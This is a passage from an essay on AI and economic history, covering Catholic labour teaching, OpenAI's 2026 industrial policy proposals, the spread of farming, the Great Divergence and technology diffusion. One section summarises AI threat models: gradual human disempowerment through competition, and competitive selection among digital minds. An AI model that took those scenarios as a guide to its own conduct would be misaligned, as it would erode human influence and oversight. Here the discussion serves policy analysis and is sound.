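Acemoglu and Johnson's case is stronger for the period after 1860, when wages grew faster than output per worker and labour regained the share of national income it had lost. Allen's model reproduces this rise without including politics, though it fits this period less accurately than the earlier decades. The model also assumes that competition sets each worker's pay at what an extra worker adds to output, which rules out any effect of bargaining. Its success is therefore weak evidence that unions did not matter. Most likely, demand for labour started wages rising,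 and workers later gained more from that demand by organising than they would have without doing so.

### From *Rerum Novarum* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIII published the encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, a formal letter on capital and labour, on 15 May 1891. He defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also wrote that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, even if the worker has agreed to less. He said that workers may form associations and that the state should protect them from excessive hours. British wages had been rising for about fifty years, so the letter came far too late to end Engels' pause. It instead influenced later reform. John Ryan, an American priest, used it to argue for a legal minimum wage in *A Living Wage* (1906) and later supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal.

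Cardinal Robert Prevost chose the name Leo XIV when he became pope in May 2025. He told the cardinals that he had *Rerum Novarum* in mind, because the world faces another industrial revolution and AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He made the link formal a year later by signing his own encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

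The fourth chapter of Leo XIV's letter *Magnifica Humanitas* covers the value of work, the dignity of workers, unemployment and fair pay, according to a Catholic Stand commentary of the same name. Leo XIV criticises an "anti-human vision" in which a full life means having more, so for him unemployment involves more than lost income. He also accepts that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and that even their makers only partly understand them.

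Catholic Stand praises that admission but finds the chapter on work disappointing, because it relies on ideas from 1891 and from *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical. The criticism has force, since Leo XIII based his argument on mutual need, writing that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". A duty to pay a living wage does not help someone whom no firm needs to hire. Other parts of the older teaching would still apply, including Leo XIII's insistence that the state has a special duty to the poor, but they support guaranteed incomes or shared ownership more than better terms of employment.

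### OpenAI's appeal to the New Deal

OpenAI made a secular version of the argument on 6 April 2026, in a paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Gardels quotes its historical case at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI wrote that past transitions eventually brought more prosperity, but that "proactive political choices" were needed to spread it. Its examples are the Progressive Era, a period of American reform from the 1890s to the 1910s, and the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s. Together they brought labour protections, safety standards, a social safety net and wider education. OpenAI expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the cleverest people, to need an even more ambitious response.

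About half of the proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* concern the economy. The rest, such as audits of the most powerful models and a system for reporting accidents, concern safety. Several of the economic proposals have fairly close precedents in the New Deal.

| OpenAI's proposal | Nearest earlier reform | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, training and wage insurance that expand when AI disrupts work | Unemployment insurance, 1935 | Extra help would start and stop at set thresholds |
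| Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | Overtime law behind the 40-hour week, 1938 | The 1938 law bound employers; the trials would be temporary |
| A formal say for workers in how employers use AI | Wagner Act, 1935 | The Act made employers bargain with unions |
| Affordable access to AI for everyone | Federal loans for rural power lines, from 1935 | OpenAI would be one of the suppliers |
| A public wealth fund that pays returns to citizens | None in the New Deal; Alaska's oil fund, 1976, is closer | Citizens would share in company profits |

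According to The Decoder, OpenAI suggests higher taxes on large capital gains and lasting profits from AI, and possibly taxes on automated labour, to pay for public programmes as income from work shrinks. It also wants benefits such as health insurance to follow people from job to job.

The wealth fund is the most important departure from the 1930s because it would give people an income that does not depend on having a job. Gardels supports it for this reason, noting that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, though Altman's 2021 plan had proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies. More recently he suggested that OpenAI and its leading rivals each give a 5% stake to such a fund, according to the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which cites the Financial Times. That would be worth only two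 years of the earlier tax. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth about $150 per American, which would pay about $7 a year at a 5% return.

### Criticism from left and right

Critics on the left doubt that OpenAI's proposals are sincere. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls OpenAI's paper marketing in the form of policy. He points out that it recommends measures similar to those in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and accident reports and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules, or to the bill's details. He also thinks the proposed wealth fund would tie citizens' incomes to the success of AI companies, which could make voters reluctant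 to restrain them.

*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports other objections. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank said that no one has a larger interest in the debate than OpenAI, though she thought the paper deserved serious attention. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said the ideas were familiar and the paper lacked a means of carrying them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that such reforms will not happen without heavy political work, so the paper gives cover to "regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money on supporting them. Instead, a political group whose largest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

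The paper committed OpenAI to very little. The announcement that accompanied it, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "early and exploratory" and promised to gather comments, hold discussions and fund research. In August the company kept its promise to fund research by giving 14 outside projects a total of $1 million, plus computing credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One project will study how to tax an economy with less income from work, and another will design insurance for people whose whole occupation declines. Results are due in 2027. The research is useful, but unlike the laws of the New Deal, it places no obligations on employers.

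Critics on the right say OpenAI picked a bad historical model. In *Welcome to the Machine*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, Crews (2026) argues that the Progressive Era and the New Deal entrenched bureaucracy, distorted markets and left the country with lasting costs. He doubts that temporary support would ever end. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) likes the proposed portable benefits but cites research linking higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. He also thinks governments that have run up $1.48 trillion in pension debt should not manage a wealth fund.

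Crews is too sweeping about temporary support, since the extra federal unemployment benefits of the pandemic ended in September 2021. The evidence for the broader charge is stronger. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that early New Deal policies, which let industries fix prices if they raised wages, greatly slowed the recovery from the Depression. American workers also gained from electricity before Roosevelt took office. David and Wright found that industrial wages had already risen sharply by the 1920s, though lower immigration was probably part of the reason.

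OpenAI mainly claims, however, that reform spread prosperity, which is easier to defend. Wages and productivity rose together in the United States from 1945 to about 1980, when unions were strong, although high demand and weak foreign competition also helped. The benefits were also uneven. The Wagner Act left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. Who Built America?'s *Radicals and Reformers in the Progressive Era, 1900-1914* concludes that the earlier reforms achieved less than promised and that Black Americans lost ground, but that the reforms laid the foundations for the New Deal.

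### Whether workers would keep their bargaining power

Both the British and American reforms came when employers badly needed workers. A strike gets results because it stops production. Suppose an insurer would lose $2 million a week if its claims staff walked out. If AI could handle 90% of the claims, the same strike would cost the insurer $200,000 a week, and the staff would have far less bargaining power, even if the insurer had dismissed none of them.

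As machines replaced them, the handloom weavers petitioned and went on strike, but Parliament turned them down even though there were nearly a quarter of a million of them. The stronger unions of the later nineteenth century belonged to engineers, miners and spinners, whose labour the new economy needed. So the workers who won concessions were mostly not the ones whom machines had replaced. If AI replaces only a few occupations, other workers could still bargain and might win protections that cover everyone. If it can do most work, workers would be seeking reform from a weaker position than any who won it during industrialisation.

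Vincent, in *People-first policy ideas*, suggests that workers will gain new leverage from their data, especially their judgements of how well a new AI system does their job. An employer needs those judgements as long as the system makes mistakes that only an experienced person would notice. But this leverage would shrink as the systems improved, and to use it workers would have to withhold their data together, which is as hard to organise as a strike.

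Most weavers could not vote, but their modern counterparts can. Voters do not have to be useful to an employer to win a pension, and retired people have defended theirs very successfully even though they cannot strike. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of OpenAI's proposals could pass only if AI caused enough disruption to break up existing political coalitions. Waiting for that is risky for workers, because the disruption would also reduce their bargaining power at work and leave them relying almost entirely on their votes.

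## The view that AI may spread even if it harms people, as farming did

Workers who wait for AI to cause disruption before demanding protection assume that governments will still be able to act by then. Some writers doubt this, because competition can spread a technology whether or not it improves people's lives. Their main historical example is farming, which spread across most of the inhabited world even though many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers who came before them.

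The comparison is about why a technology spreads, not how fast. It depends on the claims that farming made life worse for many of the people who took it up and that it spread anyway because of competition.

### The health of early farmers

In 1984, the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies comparing skeletons from before and after farming arrived in many regions. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, research in the 1980s linked farming to shorter adults and more bone disease, and later studies have largely confirmed this. In a few populations, height stayed the same or rose slightly for a while.

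Adult height is useful evidence because hunger and illness in childhood both stunt growth. Teeth are useful too, because a badly ill or underfed child may stop forming enamel for a time, which leaves a permanent groove or pit. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes such defects from the period when farming emerged there. Tooth decay also became more common in many farming populations.

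In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (2016), Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock studied 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in central and southeast Europe. They found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, with less meat, and a failed harvest could leave a whole village hungry. Settled life also exposed them to more infections. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that crowding and contact with animals could have made farmers ill even if farming was a better way of getting food. He therefore measured farming's productivity separately from farmers' health.

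### How much food an hour of farming produced

*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers* (Bowles, 2011) compares the calories people get from an hour of foraging with those from an hour of growing cereals by hand. It uses records of recent foragers and farmers, along with archaeological evidence, and leaves out anyone with guns or motorised equipment.

Counting only the hours spent in the field would make farming look more productive than it was. Suppose a family works 100 hours to grow grain containing 300,000 kilocalories, or 3,000 per hour of field work. If the family loses a tenth of the grain in storage, keeps a tenth for seed and spends another 100 hours husking and grinding the rest, it gets 240,000 kilocalories for 200 hours of work, or 1,200 an hour.

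On this fuller accounting, Bowles found an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour for farming and 1,662 for foraging. Farmers also had to wait months for their food and depended on fewer species, so a bad year hurt them more. After he adjusted for the delay and the risk, the figures were 951 for farming and 1,628 for foraging. Farming was therefore about three-fifths as productive.

Most of the known biases in the data favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and cereals improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on poor land that farmers did not want. But Bowles had data on few foraging populations, and their returns varied widely. One statistical test showed a clear difference between farming and foraging, and another showed only a borderline one. His estimate is good evidence against the idea that farming spread because it saved work, though the exact ratio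 is uncertain. It doesn't show that farmers ate less, because they could make up the difference by working longer.

### How farming could spread anyway

A forager could gain from planting a small plot even if farming yielded less than foraging on average. If, for example, hunting brings in 3,000 kilocalories an hour, gathering small seeds 700 and gardening 1,000, a family is better off gardening than gathering seeds. But by the same reasoning it should never give up hunting, so Bowles needed another explanation for why farming became the main way of life.

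His explanation starts with the few places where local conditions made full-time farming worthwhile. Farming produced more food from each piece of land, so more people could live there. Families who stayed in one place could also raise children more easily than families who moved camp, and had them closer together. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their fertility and numbers rose, perhaps because their bodies put more energy into reproduction and less into growth.

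Farmers also had stored food and livestock worth stealing, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons. With more people and weapons, they could push into their neighbours' land. Foragers then had to leave, fight or start farming.

In an invented example, two bands of 100 people share a valley whose wild food provides 500,000 kilocalories a day. Each band takes half, or 2,500 per person. The first band begins to farm, gains another 190,000 a day from grain and grows to 200 people. It uses its greater numbers to take 70% of the wild food. The second band can then do better by farming too, and once it has also grown to 200 people, the two bands share the wild food equally again.

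| What the bands do | People in the valley | Daily kilocalories per person, first band | Daily kilocalories per person, second band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forage | 200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Only the first farms | 300 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| Both farm | 400 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Both return to foraging | 400 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Each band gains by taking up farming, whether or not the other does, but the average person ends up with 12% less food than before. The bands can't go back to foraging because there are now 400 people, who would starve on the wild food that fed 200 well.

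The result depends on the first band's ability to take its neighbours' land. If both bands had kept to a fixed boundary, the first would have had 440,000 kilocalories for 200 people, or 2,200 each, and would have done better to stay small and forage.

### Grain and the first states

The political scientist James C. Scott gave another reason farming could be hard to escape. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he argued that early states depended on cereals because cereals are unusually easy to tax. They grow above ground and ripen together, so a tax collector knows when to come and roughly how much to expect. Grain also keeps well and is easy to measure and carry. By contrast, a farmer can leave cassava in the ground for months, and an official who wanted a share would have to dig it up.

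Scott stressed that the first states in Mesopotamia appeared thousands of years after people there domesticated cereals, so farming did not automatically lead to states. Once states existed, their rulers had good reasons to keep people growing grain, and used forced labour and captives to do it.

In *The Origin of the State* (2021), Mayshar and colleagues tested a similar idea against the older theory that productive land created a surplus, which then supported rulers. They found that growing cereals led to more hierarchical societies, but found no similar effect for productive land. This supports Scott's emphasis on how easily rulers could seize a crop. It also means farming's harms depended partly on which plants people grew and who controlled the harvest.

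### Doubts about the evidence

In 1992, James Wood and colleagues described the "osteological paradox", a serious problem with judging health from skeletons. A cemetery contains only people who died, and many diseases mark bone slowly. Suppose the same infection strikes two villages. Badly fed children in the first die within a week, before their bones change. Better-fed children in the second survive, and their bones still carry the marks when they die decades later. An archaeologist who counts marked skeletons would conclude that the second village was less healthy.

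Average height is hard to interpret for a related reason. If farming helped more weak children survive, the average adult could be shorter even though no individual was worse off. In *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues write that the paradox has made research more rigorous, but that some researchers treat it as insurmountable or just acknowledge it and move on. They hope that computer simulations of individual lives will help.

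Farmers' weaker bones are also ambiguous evidence of harm. According to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, weaker bones need not have caused more fractures if they were still strong enough for daily use. Researchers used to attribute them to less active lives, but farmers today are often at least as active as foragers, and farmers' children start work earlier.

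The paradox makes any single cemetery weak evidence. It explains the whole pattern less convincingly, because height fell in many regions and there are good reasons to expect worse diets and more infection. Health probably declined in many early farming populations, though not all, and skeletons cannot show whether people were less happy.

The long overlap between foraging and farming is stronger evidence against the idea that competition forced people to farm. People at Jeftelik in western Syria harvested wild cereals about 14,000 years ago, but according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, cutting them with sickles was only a small part of a flexible way of gathering plants. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes the move to farming in the Near East as "mosaic-like and protracted", following different routes in different areas.

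Some groups even gave up farming. *Spread of the cycles* attributes this to population density. Where people were few, foraging yielded more than farming. As the population grew, each extra forager found less, while farmers could still clear new land, so beyond a certain density some farming became worthwhile. If the population fell, people could go back to foraging. They were therefore trapped, as in the valley example, only where populations stayed dense, and for a very long time many people could choose how much to farm.

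### From farming to AI

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explicitly links the spread of farming to AI. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and farming is his main historical example. The writer Jared Diamond once called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it.

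Assadi worries that the same could happen with digital minds, meaning AI systems or copies of human brains that do most of the world's work. Owners could copy and edit these minds quickly, and would make more of the ones that worked hardest. After many rounds, the minds running the economy might have lost any trait that did not help them compete, possibly including consciousness. This is highly speculative, as Assadi says. In an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, he also allowed that farming might have been better for people. Even then, the spread of farming would still show that a huge change can happen without anyone deciding on it.

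Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applies the argument to technology in general. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after farming began. He said a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His best example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries. American steamships arrived with cannon in 1853, and within decades Japan had adopted Western industry and weapons.

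In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that AI could harm people through ordinary competition. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions will lose to firms that don't, and governments may fear falling behind their rivals. People could then lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

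Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Redistribution, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make this worse by leaving citizens reliant on a government that no longer needed them. The wealth fund that OpenAI proposed would have this problem unless citizens had firm legal control of it.

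*Gradual Disempowerment* does not compare AI to early farming. The closest it comes is an image of people living like cattle on an industrial farm, fed by systems they can neither understand nor influence. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 article in which Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Garfinkel also supervised Assadi's paper, and Dafoe was the founding director of the centre where Assadi wrote it, so the agreement between these writers is not independent support for the argument.

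Unlike farming, AI may also reduce the number of people that a successful organisation needs. The rulers of Scott's grain states treated farmers badly but needed as many of them as possible, and farming groups outcompeted others partly by having more children. The history of farming supports the claim that competition can spread something harmful, but it includes no example of institutions that can do without people.

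Gradual disempowerment scenarios also assume that AI will keep advancing while people lose influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. This assumption is open to question because AI companies need customers, electricity and public order, and mass unemployment could threaten all three.

### Whether modern states could choose differently

Early farmers could not have known what farming would do to their descendants, or agreed on a response with people a continent away. Modern governments can study a technology as it spreads, and they have sometimes acted together. Assadi's example is the agreement to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Many countries also restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage.

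People can sometimes reach agreement without a government. Assadi gives an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who were at risk of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Assadi thinks that only a world government, strong cooperation between states, or defences good enough for a community to ignore its rivals could prevent an unchosen future. In the valley, these would be a ruler over both bands, a treaty on the hunting grounds, or a river that the foragers could easily hold. If someone puts the chance of no world government at 80%, the chance of no strong cooperation in that case at 70%, and the chance of no such defences without either at 50%, the chance of having none of the three is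 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%. These figures are only illustrative, but a person would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

Dafoe notes that military competition has declined greatly, which gives countries more freedom than early farming societies had. But the successful agreements are not very close precedents for AI. Industry found substitutes for CFCs at a bearable cost, and the fishers of Alanya could see who was in the wrong spot. Limits on AI could mean giving up large gains, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to evade a rule to grow with the value lost by following it. They still think people can intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. If only some countries adopted such limits, the strongest economies might be those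 where people had the least influence. A government's freedom to hold back therefore depends largely on how much its country would lose by adopting AI later than its rivals.

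## The view that early adopters will pull ahead, as industrial nations did

Governments fear being late with AI partly because the countries that industrialised late fell so far behind. From about 1800, the income gap between industrialising countries and the rest of the world widened, which historians call the Great Divergence. Some people think AI could open a similar gap, and that a country needs to adopt it early to end up on the richer side.

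### How far China and India fell behind

The economist Angus Maddison estimated yearly income per person around the world over several centuries. The table gives his figures in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Year | Britain | China | India | Britain's income compared with China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | $1,250 | $600 | $550 | 2.1 times |
| 1820 | $1,706 | $600 | $533 | 2.8 times |
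| 1870 | $3,190 | $530 | $533 | 6.0 times |
| 1913 | $4,921 | $552 | $673 | 8.9 times |
| 1950 | $6,939 | $448 | $619 | 15.5 times |

British income grew by only about 1.1% a year between 1820 and 1913, too little for anyone to notice from one year to the next. The gap between Britain and China became enormous because this growth continued for generations while Chinese income did not grow. China did not reach Britain's 1820 income until the late 1980s.

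In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, the lower Yangtze valley, was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain overcame this shortage partly because its coal lay close to its towns and workshops, whereas most of China's lay in the north-west, far from the Yangtze. Britain also got cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, much of it produced by enslaved people. Pomeranz calculated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have taken 23 million acres of grazing, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land.

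The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives most weight to ideas. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that Europe's many rival states gave thinkers somewhere to flee when a ruler disliked their work, and that scholars built on each other's findings across borders. He has also stressed that Britain had unusually many mechanics who could turn a clever design into a working machine. In 2018, Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated that even the Yangtze region had fallen clearly behind by 1750. Their estimate supports an earlier date for the divergence than Pomeranz's, though coal and cotton could still explain why the gap kept growing after 1800.

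Applied to AI, Pomeranz's account suggests that countries need cheap energy and secure supplies, while Mokyr's suggests that they need skilled people and a free exchange of ideas. Neither account supports the lesson that China and India should have bought machines sooner. India had little freedom to do so, since the East India Company ruled much of it by 1820 and British governments later kept its market open to cloth from Lancashire's mills.

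### The White House report on a second divergence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists who advise the US president, asks whether AI will cause a second divergence if it proves as transformative as the industrial revolution. The Council does not answer directly, but concludes that AI could significantly raise the output of "countries that embrace it", and that the United States leads on most measures of investment, performance and use.

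The Council's table of forecasts begins with Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.9 to 1.6% to American output over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% for the world, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45% for the United States. The last entry, "≥45%", is Hanson's estimate for machines that can do every job. It is not comparable with the others, because it is a yearly growth rate and they are total additions to output. An economy that gains 45% over ten years grows by an extra 3.8% a year, but one that grows by 45% every year becomes 41 times larger in that time. The Council explains the difference in a note but still writes that AI could raise output by between 1% and more than 45%.

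The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats most of the January text. It replaces Hanson's figure in the table with "See note" but keeps the misleading range in the text. In January the Council asked whether "we [should] expect" a second divergence, but in the chapter it asks more cautiously whether AI "could" lead to one.

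Only one of the forecasts bears directly on that question. Cristian Alonso and colleagues estimated that AI could add between 4.7% and 19.5% to American output, with the highest gains if it mainly replaces unskilled workers. Poor countries have many such workers, and their low wages are a large part of what attracts investors. If machines could do the same work cheaply, investment would flow to rich countries instead, and incomes could diverge even if every country had the same AI.

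The Council also compares AI with the railways. It calculates that AI investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and notes that railway investment grew from 0.2% of output in 1830 to 2.6% in 1854. The Council admits that these are different measures. It then suggests that the AI boom "seemingly" rules out the lowest forecasts. This is a mistake, because a new data centre counts towards output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it, whereas Acemoglu was estimating the gain to the economy after ten years. The railways also attracted heavy investment, but the economic historian Robert Fogel concluded in 1964 that they had added surprisingly little to what the American economy could produce, largely because boats could have carried much of the freight.

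The Council leaves out AI that could do everything people can, because the effects would be too different from anything seen today. It counts ChatGPT and AI agents as "specialized" systems. This is a reasonable limit for a forecast, but it excludes the kind of AI most likely to match the industrial revolution. Most of the remaining forecasts are no higher than the 14% that the Council cites for the information technology revolution. Computers and the internet did not bring a second divergence, and the Council points out that many poorer countries have grown faster than rich ones over the past 25 years.

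The report supports the Trump administration's programme of tax breaks for data centre equipment, faster permits, lighter regulation, more energy production and exports of American AI. These measures mostly help companies build AI. Even the policies listed under "Adoption and Usage" are about energy supply, and none covers training workers or helping ordinary firms reorganise.

The Council opens by quoting Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. But in industrialisation, coming first mattered less than taking part. Britain started first, yet American income per person rose from about three-quarters of Britain's in 1820 to 8% above it in 1913, according to Maddison. The countries that fell furthest behind were those that hardly industrialised.

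### Dominating new industries or spreading them widely

According to leading-sector theory, a country becomes the leading power by dominating the most important new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers rise through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Applying the theory to AI means focusing on which country makes the best models and chips.

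Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country pulls ahead when it spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, which takes many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". In industrial Britain it included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures. Ding told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was explaining only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, so his account is compatible with Pomeranz's.

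| Period | New industries that drew attention | What Ding thinks mattered more | Productivity leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Cotton, steam engines | Mechanisation across many trades | Britain |
| Late nineteenth century | German chemicals | American machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| 1980s and 1990s | Japanese electronics | Computers throughout the American economy | United States |

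Japan is a particularly useful case because the theories predict different outcomes. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. By leading-sector theory, Japan should then have overtaken the United States, but it did not, and its economy was stagnating when American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s. Computers spread faster and more widely in the American economy, while Japan's service industries changed too little to raise national productivity much. Ding attributes this difference to America's much larger supply of people with computing skills. American universities awarded about 2,400 computer science degrees in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986.

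In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate this account with Ding. One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan never had a chance against the United States because it had far fewer people. He also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform, noting that its economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both in the early 1990s, with about 85% of American income per person and 71% of total American output.

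Those two figures are inconsistent. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American income per person implies an economy only about 43% as large. The 71% appears to reflect the yen's very high value at the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to match America's total output. But Ding's theory is about productivity, and population cannot explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up. The collapse of Japanese share and property prices after 1990 might explain it, which makes Japan weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears.

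Drezner objects more broadly that the theory is useful only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. This matters less for AI, which already has uses in most industries. It is harder to say which institutions would spread it best. Ding concedes that he does not specify what makes skill infrastructure effective, and its form has changed from evening lectures to university degrees. Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics". Ding replies that the gains from wide use are spread thinly over many people, while a single industry has a strong reason to lobby for itself, which helps explain why governments so often favour the companies that build a technology.

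Ding expects the United States to gain more from AI than China will because it has more software engineers across its economy and its firms adopt computing more readily. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen question whether the older pattern will hold. If AI can replace workers quickly and help spread itself, a country might need fewer trained people to adopt it, and America's advantage in skills would matter less.

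### Why armed forces were slow to use electricity

If an early lead in AI gave a country military superiority, rivals might never get the chance to catch up. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied electricity to test how quickly such an advantage appears. They found that armed forces, like factories, took decades to absorb it. Britain's navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half the ships in its battle fleet could aim and fire all their main guns from one central position. Germany did not fit a complete set of radio equipment to its air force until 1938.

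The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because captains at sea did not want orders from shore. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Magazines predicted electric death rays, but electricity did more for armies through communications and factory production. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

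Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces benefit most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a broad civilian industry. Russia's government understood the value of electricity, and its military trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It had good electric mines, and in 1904 it carried out the first known jamming of enemy radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

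Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines, which a navy could run with a fairly small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. This is good evidence that a weak electrical industry caused problems of its own, though Russian submarines also suffered when the war cut off supplies of German engines.

Germany fits the argument less well. Its electrical industry was larger than Britain's, yet the British became better at intercepting and reading enemy naval signals. Luck helped, since in 1914 the Russians recovered a German codebook from the wrecked cruiser *Magdeburg* and gave a copy to Britain. A broad industry seems to have been necessary for using electricity well in war, but it did not determine which country used electricity best.

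Ding and Dafoe calculate that if military AI follows electricity's timetable from the early 2010s, its largest effects might not arrive until the 2050s. If the delay is instead about 25 years, as it was for computing in the civilian economy, they would arrive in the late 2030s. They accept that adoption may be getting faster and that AI systems can act on their own in ways electric motors could not. Their history supports the prediction that a country will need many AI engineers outside its defence laboratories more strongly than the prediction that generals have thirty years to prepare.

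### Chinese models in America and computing plans in Europe

A country can use AI widely without making it. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash are adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The Republican chairs of two US House committees call this a security risk. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American alternatives.

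Under leading-sector theory, this is bad for the United States because a rival is winning customers in a crucial industry, but on Ding's view it may be good, since American firms are getting useful AI for less. A ban limited to sensitive systems would keep most of that benefit. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years, and Russia's experience with imported electrical parts helps explain this concern.

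European leaders are more worried about falling behind. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion. She said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026) describes a proposal to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and to concentrate on industries such as health, manufacturing and robotics.

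The computing centres would reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers, but Ding's cases suggest that the work in hospitals and factories would do more for productivity. If only the quality of models matters, Europe has some time to catch up. The Council cites a Microsoft estimate that seven countries, including France, had a model in the world's top 200, and that the models of Israel, the last of the seven, were only 11 months behind the best American ones.

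### Whether a short lead would matter more if growth sped up

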